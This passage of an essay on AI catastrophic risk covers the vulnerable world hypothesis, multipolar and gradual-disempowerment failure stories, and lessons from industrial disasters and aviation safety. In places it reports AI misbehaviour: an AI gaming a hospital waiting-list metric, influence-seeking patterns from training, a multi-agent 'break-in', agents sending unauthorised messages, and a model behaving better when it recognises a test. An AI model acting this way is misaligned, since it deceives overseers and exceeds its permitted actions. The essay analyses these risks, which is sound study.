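- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems that need cooperation, especially when their security is at stake.
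- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If ten million people knew how, and each had a one in ten million chance of detonating one in a given year, the chance of at least one explosion that year would be 63%, the same as for the ten developers over ten years.

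Other technologies could cause a catastrophe even if nobody wanted one. A technology might give powerful states a strong reason to attack first, or give millions of people a reason to do slight damage that adds up, as greenhouse gas emissions do. It might also be more dangerous than its developers expect. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

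Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, only greatly increased policing and global governance could protect the world against black balls in general. Protecting against some of them would require constant surveillance of everyone, and this has drawn most of the criticism.

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a state with such powers would probably do more harm than good, and that cheap vaccines or protective masks could deal with an engineered virus instead. Readers replied that Bostrom mostly analyses the idea, while the essay treats it as a recommendation, and that a virus people could stop with masks wouldn't count as a black ball. The second point is correct, but it makes the hypothesis harder to use, because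 nobody can tell beforehand whether a defence will arrive in time.

*On the vulnerable world hypothesis* notes that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. In the bomb example, if the chance per person were one in a billion instead of one in ten million, the yearly chance of an explosion would fall from 63% to 1%. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that the chance per person can change. Totalitarian governments and movements radicalise people, so a surveillance state might produce more of the people it was watching for. Ćirković also objects to comparing invention to drawing from an urn, because engineers don't invent at random and could map where the dangerous technologies lie before anyone reaches them.

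In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) proposes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that catastrophically dangerous technologies are extremely unlikely even if the world stays as it is. Nielsen sees a range of positions between the two hypotheses and thinks many disagreements about AI risk result from people holding different positions in that range. Nielsen also suggests taxing AI's dangers, much as a carbon tax does for emissions, so that safety doesn't depend on altruism.

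Someone who leans towards believing in a friendly world can still think that a few careless or malicious people could do serious harm with AI, because the hypothesis is about a much worse outcome, the end of civilisation as people know it.

### Harm without a culprit

In these examples, people could in principle find the developer, the publisher or the bomber, but Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI risk, has described disasters in which "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause". *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells stories in which humanity dies out this way. A "robust agent-agnostic process" continues much as before whichever people or machines carry out its parts. Economies and wars are examples. If one bakery closes, for instance, people in the town still get bread.

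In one of Critch's stories, automated companies trade increasingly with one another until they need nothing from anyone outside their network. Each company faces pressure to produce efficiently. If one keeps slow human managers, a faster company takes over its customers and the network continues. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch, says in a comment that people should explain such a failure by looking at the whole market, including its monopolies, regulators and unions.

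It isn't obvious where such a web goes wrong, however. A company whose AI serves its shareholders could be fully automated and as efficient as the rest. At some point it would have to use resources in a way its shareholders didn't want, and we need to explain why its AI would do that. One answer is that the AI isn't so well aligned after all. Another is that it serves its shareholders well but harms everyone else, like a factory that poisons a river.

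Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* focuses mainly on misaligned AI. In its slow scenario, AI makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure. For example, a hospital might tell an AI to shorten its waiting list, and the AI might do so by making the list harder to join. Managers at every hospital that buys the system would then see their waiting lists shrink. In its fast scenario, training produces patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns.

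After Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which society handles AI more competently than he expects but the outcome is still worse than he expects. He put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of those counts, so it illustrates how competent people could fail and is not a forecast.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI tried to seize power and AI capabilities improved only gradually. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve people today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems depend on people. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials to cooperate, which has given even harsh governments a reason to educate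 their citizens.

If AI can do the same work better and more cheaply, that reason weakens. A hypothetical country shows how this might happen:

1. An accounting firm gives most of its junior work to AI agents. They do it well, and the firm cuts its fees by a third. Its rivals have to follow or close.
2. Students see this and stop training as accountants. Ten years later, few people are able to check the agents' work.
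3. Other industries go the same way. National income triples, from 100 to 300, but total wages stay at 60.
4. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. Its revenue rises from 26 to 66, while the share that comes from wages drops from 69% to 27%.
5. Voters ask for a law that would make people approve important business decisions. AI companies warn that they would move abroad. The government can't afford to lose them, so it drops the law.

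Nobody in this chain breaks a rule, and every AI does what its owner asked. Workers earn as much in total as before and the government is richer, so most of the usual statistics look excellent. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

The later steps depend on the earlier ones but don't follow automatically. The country could tax profits more heavily, or agree a minimum rate with its neighbours so that companies couldn't lower their taxes by moving there. Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressures to undermine such efforts, because companies that grow rich from AI can spend money to change both policy and public opinion.

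### What groups of AI agents have done

These stories concern whole societies, which nobody can experiment on, but developers do run large groups of AI agents. The Hugging Face break-in was in effect an unplanned experiment on such a group. No single agent needed to plan the whole break-in. An evaluation of a single agent could easily have missed the behaviour, since much of it depended on messages from the other agents.

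The case is weaker evidence for the arguments of Critch and of Kulveit and colleagues, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model working for one company on one kind of task. Agents belonging to competing companies might cooperate much less.

Copies of a model are also poor at checking each other. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when agents share a weakness, they can all reach the same wrong answer with high confidence, and a supervisor will take this for agreement. Three independent checkers that each miss 10% of faults would together miss only 0.1%, but three copies that all miss the same 10% are no better than one.

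*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) calls for evaluations that track how AI systems and their surroundings change together. It treats each deployment as an intervention in a connected system that creates winners, losers and side effects the technology wasn't designed to handle.

### Can laws, markets and owners correct the drift?

Optimists reply that people own the companies, elect the governments and can change the rules when they dislike the results. An AI that faithfully serves its owners would tell them if the business was heading toward an outcome they didn't want, and would stop if they told it to. Better-aligned AI could also help voters and regulators understand what was going on. On this view, gradual disempowerment needs either misaligned AI or owners who are content with the outcome, and the second case would be the familiar political problem of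 a few people having too much power.

States that don't depend on their citizens' work don't always neglect them. Norway's government gets a large income from oil, and Norway is still a democracy, although it was one before it found oil.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points to a questionable assumption in such scenarios, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. Large-scale job losses could bring strikes, lost customers and new governments long before voters became powerless, and any of these might slow AI down.

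Kulveit and colleagues can answer that owners may not be able to follow what their AI systems do, because the systems will do too much, too fast. An owner who slows them down to understand them will lose money to one who doesn't. They also write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, although they suggest some partial measures. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places much of the remedy outside AI companies, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's basic needs are met, neither of which a responsible developer can do alone.

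Much depends on whether people act while they still have the power to do so, and a slow process at least gives them signs to watch for. Labour's share of US income has stayed near 60% for over a century, through many waves of automation, which optimists can take as a sign that new work always appears. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it may replace people in nearly all mental work, including the new jobs. If they are right, labour's share should start to fall and keep falling, probably while most people can still vote for higher taxes on profits.

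## What disasters in other industries show and do not show

Much of the argument so far rests on models and a few years of experience with AI. Writers on AI risk often look for support in disasters from other industries, which have handled dangerous technology for much longer. But a disaster supports the claim about responsible developers only if the people involved made a real effort to avoid serious harm. Several commonly cited examples don't meet this condition, because people hid what they knew or ignored warnings.

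### Challenger and the slow acceptance of damage

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the joint's rubber seals, called O-rings, didn't work properly in the cold.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem back to 1977, when a pressure test showed that the joint opened under load, although its designers at the contractor Morton Thiokol had expected it to close. Engineers at NASA objected to the design in memos, and at least one apparently got no reply. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas burned into an O-ring. NASA and Thiokol had expected no such damage, but as it recurred, they raised the amount they considered acceptable.

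On a call the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. It was 36°F (2°C) at liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. NASA managers had objected to the delay. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and one told the head of engineering to put on a "management hat". They came back in favour of launching. The Presidential Commission concluded that they had changed their position "to accommodate a major customer". Nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer to the call, and the officials who gave final approval never heard about the argument.

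NASA was under schedule pressure before the Challenger disaster, as the Presidential Commission's chapter on schedules shows. It flew nine shuttle missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and wanted 24 a year by 1990. It had promised customers that their satellites would go up on time, and many contract workers at the launch site were working 72 hours a week or more. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* repeats the commission's judgement that the country's reliance on the shuttle created "relentless pressure" to fly more often. Some writers on AI risk cite Challenger as a disaster without competitive pressure, since the space race with the Soviet Union was largely over. That is hard to accept, because managers had reasons to hurry similar to those in a race, even though NASA wasn't trying to finish first.

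The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger launch as an example of misconduct but changed course after reading NASA's records. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) explains the launch as the result of "mistake, not misconduct". Vaughan calls what went wrong the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from what they expected as normal. After a flight, engineers would find damage, treat it as a possible danger, analyse it and judge the risk acceptable, and the shuttle would fly again. Each decision became a precedent for the next, so nobody had to decide to take a large new risk.

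Vaughan gives two reasons why nobody stopped this. First, engineers and managers took for granted that they had to balance safety against cost and schedule. One manager said faulty parachutes took up far more of the working day than O-rings, because a booster that sank in the sea cost money and an eroded ring didn't. Second, higher levels of review received less information. Engineers might argue all day over thick packs of charts at the lowest level, but the top-level review had two pages of material and lasted ten minutes.

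The two accounts disagree about how badly the managers behaved. The commission was angry that a manager had waived a formal restriction on launching six times in a row. Vaughan found that a waiver at NASA was a signed document that followed an extra review, so the manager had kept to the rules. But people can follow every rule and still ignore a good objection. Vaughan also points out that a 1977 memo by the NASA engineer Leon Ray called leaving the joint unchanged unacceptable, not the joint itself. This is right, but perhaps a little generous to NASA, because according to the commission, Ray also wrote a 1979 memo that called Thiokol's confidence in the joint "completely unacceptable".

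The shuttle's 24 successful flights before Challenger's last one made the danger harder to see. Even if each flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been 38%. By the same reasoning as for clean AI tests, those flights could rule out only a risk above about 12%. Yet some NASA managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, according to the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission.

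The same pattern recurred in 2003. Insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank on many earlier flights before a piece damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, killing another seven people. "I can't believe we did this again," a woman told Vaughan in tears at a NASA lunch after the investigation.

AI companies could easily fall into the same habit. OpenAI's quick restart after its agents first sent unauthorised messages may be an example, though a few days is hardly long enough for anything to become normal.

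### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only whether the control system was signaling the valve to open. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. They also thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The reactor building held in most of the radioactive material, and the accident caused no known deaths.

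The operators at Three Mile Island wanted to keep the reactor safe, and no competitor was rushing them. Of the disasters usually cited, this accident is the best example of technical surprise, but the surprise was avoidable. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote a memo warning about it, but the warning didn't reach Three Mile Island.

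The President's Commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident found that the owner's quality checks hadn't covered the relief valve. A supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. John Kemeny, the commission's chairman, recalled in MIT Technology Review that someone in charge of training had told the investigators that the first rule was to keep engineers out of operator training, because they couldn't explain things clearly.

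The Chernobyl disaster of April 26, 1986, also began during an attempt to make a plant safer. The operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running if the plant lost power. They had trouble controlling the reactor and went ahead at less than a third of the planned power, with nearly all the control rods out. Then they started an emergency shutdown, which drove the rods back in.

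The rods had graphite sections attached below the part that absorbs neutrons. As the rods moved down from their highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs neutrons better than graphite does, so for a few seconds the shutdown increased the reaction there. Safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded in 1992 that this effect was probably decisive.

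The effect surprised the operators, but the designers already knew about it. Staff at a plant in Lithuania had found it in 1983, and the chief designer told other plants and promised changes, but made none. According to Chornobyl NPP's own account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, tests in 1983 had also documented the effect in the reactor that later exploded. The rules required operators to shut down the reactor if too few rods remained in the core. But the plant's deputy chief engineer complained in Nuclear Engineering International that the documents never said the emergency system could do the opposite of its job in those conditions. The engineer was not a neutral source, having supervised the test that ended in the explosion and later gone to prison for it, but the IAEA's advisers also found that the operators didn't know about the effect.

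The international review of the Chernobyl accident in August 1986 put too much of the blame on the operators because Soviet experts hadn't disclosed the flaw in the control rods. The operators were still criticised for changing the test on the spot and running the reactor for about 11 hours with its emergency cooling disconnected. By August 1986, the Soviet authorities had reported 31 deaths and the evacuation of 135,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. Estimates of later cancer deaths run into the thousands.

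Chernobyl shows that a catastrophe can happen without commercial competition. It isn't an example of a responsible developer, though, because the people who knew about the reactor's design flaw neither fixed it nor made sure the operators understood it, and no independent regulator could force them to.

### Two leaks from laboratories

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. A former head of Soviet bioweapons research later said that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift had started the machinery without it. The staff surely didn't mean to harm people nearby, but the laboratory belonged to a weapons programme that broke an international treaty, and for more than a decade the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

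The Birmingham case is closer to the premise that most developers act responsibly. In 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, became the last person known to have died of smallpox. She worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. The laboratory's head, Henry Bedson, was a respected scientist whose research supported the campaign to eradicate smallpox. The World Health Organization wanted fewer laboratories to keep the virus and had concerns about this one. The laboratory was due to close at the end of the year, which created pressure to finish the work.

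A government inquiry found serious lapses in the laboratory's precautions and thought the virus had probably travelled up a service duct. It also found that Bedson hadn't told the authorities about changes to the research that affected safety, and that official inspectors had twice let the work continue in unsuitable rooms. A court acquitted the university because the prosecution couldn't prove how the virus had reached Parker. Good intentions, expertise and outside inspection did not prevent her infection.

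Of the usual examples, these leaks come closest to the spread of dangerous capabilities, but only loosely. They show that containment can fail for mundane reasons, which is a fair warning to companies that guard model weights, but they aren't cases of a capability passing from careful people to careless ones. The spread of nuclear weapons is a better comparison. It has been slower than many people feared, with nine countries having them after eight decades, but enriching uranium is much harder than copying a file.

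### The 737 MAX and leaded petrol

The Boeing 737 MAX is the clearest example of competitive pressure. In December 2010, Boeing's rival Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines, and airlines rushed to order it. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but in 2011 it decided to put bigger engines on its old 737 instead, which was quicker. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by itself. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time.

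Airlines didn't want to pay for extra training, and Boeing had promised one of them a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed time in a simulator, so Boeing had a reason to present MCAS as a minor change. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing kept assuming that pilots would react within about four seconds.

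In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor reading triggered its flight-control software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then estimated that the software might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if it wasn't fixed, but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. Less than five months later, a second plane crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people.

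Nobody at Boeing wanted the 737 MAX crashes, and many of its engineers were no doubt conscientious. But in 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, the plane's flight-control software. The case therefore supports the claim that competition can weaken safety at a company with a long safety record, but not the claim that disasters can happen even to companies that are open about their risks.

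Leaded petrol fits even less well. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, yet CeSIA's *Risk Amplifiers*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, lists leaded petrol among technologies found to be harmful only after their release. General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Alcohol also worked, but the company couldn't control the market for it with a patent. In 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after suffering hallucinations. The next year, public health experts warned a government conference that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the public.

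After a short study, a government committee found no good reason to ban leaded petrol, but it wanted more research. For decades, the industry paid for most of that research. Scientists learned much later how badly small amounts of lead harm children, so part of the damage was unknown at first. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

| Case | Main mechanism | Warning beforehand | Fits responsible conduct? |
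|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Organisational failure under schedule pressure | O-ring damage on earlier flights, engineers' objections | Partly, and historians disagree |
| Three Mile Island | Technical surprise | Same fault at another plant | Mostly, though training was poor |
| Chernobyl | Organisational failure | Designers knew of the rod flaw | No |
| Sverdlovsk | Failed containment | Unclear | No |
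| Birmingham | Failed containment | Official concerns about the laboratory | Partly |
| 737 MAX | Competition | Simulator test, then the first crash | No, because of the deception |
| Leaded petrol | Commercial gain, slow harm | Workers' deaths, doctors' warnings | No |

Only three of the seven cases come close to the premise of responsible behaviour, and together they killed eight people. The deadlier cases all involved concealment, neglect or both. This is a small sample, chosen because the cases are memorable, so it can't show how often careful organisations fail. Nearly every case had a warning that somebody could have acted on, which is some comfort. But a developer may stop being responsible without knowing it. NASA's engineers thought they were being careful, and Boeing had been making airliners for decades.

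### Are some accidents unavoidable?

After Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems have *complex interactions*, meaning they affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. The systems are also *tightly coupled*, meaning one failure quickly leads to another, with little time or slack for anyone to step in.

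An assembly line is tightly coupled but fairly simple. If one station stops, the next has nothing to do, and everyone can see why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because if one department gets its timetable wrong, the others can still teach. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, a maintenance tag, which no designer would think of as part of the reactor's safety system, covered a light that would have shown the operators that an important valve was closed.

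The shuttle had about 60,000 parts, according to Vaughan. Engineers can test each one, but 60,000 parts make about 1.8 billion pairs. In most pairs, the two parts never affect each other, but it is hard to know in advance in which pairs they will.

Perrow thought the obvious remedies conflict. Tightly coupled systems need strict central rules because people have no time to debate, but complex systems need people on the spot to be free to improvise because rules can't cover every situation. Extra safety devices don't necessarily help, since each one adds parts that can interact with the rest of the system.

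Researchers at Berkeley disagreed with Perrow after studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. They called these *high-reliability organisations* because all three ran dangerous systems with remarkably few serious accidents. On a carrier, jets land on a moving deck among fuel and explosives, and many of the crew are very young. The researchers found that the crew followed a strict hierarchy in routine work but deferred to whoever knew most when something went wrong, a combination Perrow thought impossible.

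These organisations also reward people for admitting mistakes. In one well-known story, a sailor on an aircraft carrier reported losing a tool on the deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent planes to land elsewhere while they searched for it, and the next day the ship's officers praised the sailor at a ceremony.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No weapon had ever gone off by accident, which looks like high reliability, but Sagan found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

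Both theories are hard to prove wrong. After an accident, Perrow's supporters can blame the system's complexity, while his opponents can say that the organisation wasn't reliable enough. Kemeny's commission concluded that people could fix every problem it found at Three Mile Island. The industry set up its own safety body, INPO, within nine months of the accident, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. No American power reactor has melted down since. That favours Perrow's opponents, although three Japanese reactors melted down in 2011.

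Groups of AI agents are plainly complex in Perrow's sense, but developers partly control how tightly coupled these systems are. Waiting periods, staged releases and a quick way to halt a model create slack. AI developers may find it harder to copy the reliability of an aircraft carrier's crew, who can practise for years on much the same equipment and know what an accident would look like.

### Why flying became so safe

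Commercial aviation is the best evidence that competition doesn't have to erode safety. Airlines compete on price, Boeing competes with Airbus, and a modern airliner is both complex and tightly coupled. Yet Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying fell about 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 per flight in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, and safety kept improving as competition increased. The government continued to regulate safety, including how often airlines had to inspect engines.

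Airliners change slowly. The first 737 entered service in 1968, and later versions still share much of its design. Airlines fly the same model for decades, so a lesson from one accident can protect passengers on thousands of other planes. AI companies replace their models so quickly that a lesson about one may not apply to its successor.

Rivals in aviation also learn from each other's failures. Under international rules, governments investigate serious accidents to prevent the next one rather than to assign blame, and they normally publish their findings. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties. AI has the beginnings of a similar system. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their 2026 break-ins, and California and the European Union require developers to report some serious incidents. But outsiders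 could investigate OpenAI's agents only on the company's terms, whereas crash investigators don't need the airline's permission.

A new airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator certifies it. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires that kind of approval for a frontier AI model, although European regulators can now restrict a model's access to the market. The 737 MAX crashes show that having a regulator isn't enough. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and the agency didn't fully understand what the plane's MCAS flight-control software could do.

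Finally, engineers understand the physics of flight. They bend a test wing to one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service, and if it holds, they can be confident that other wings built the same way will too. An AI model, unlike a wing, might behave better because it recognises the test. Developers also have no comparable theory of how a model will behave in situations they haven't tried, and this may be the hardest condition to meet.

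The aviation industry also survived and learned from each of its worst accidents, which killed hundreds of people at a time. No policy can guarantee AI the same chance, because the first AI catastrophe might be too large to recover from. Governments could still copy aviation's independent investigators and certification requirements without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. They could also slow the pace of new models, but they would first have to solve the problem of competition.
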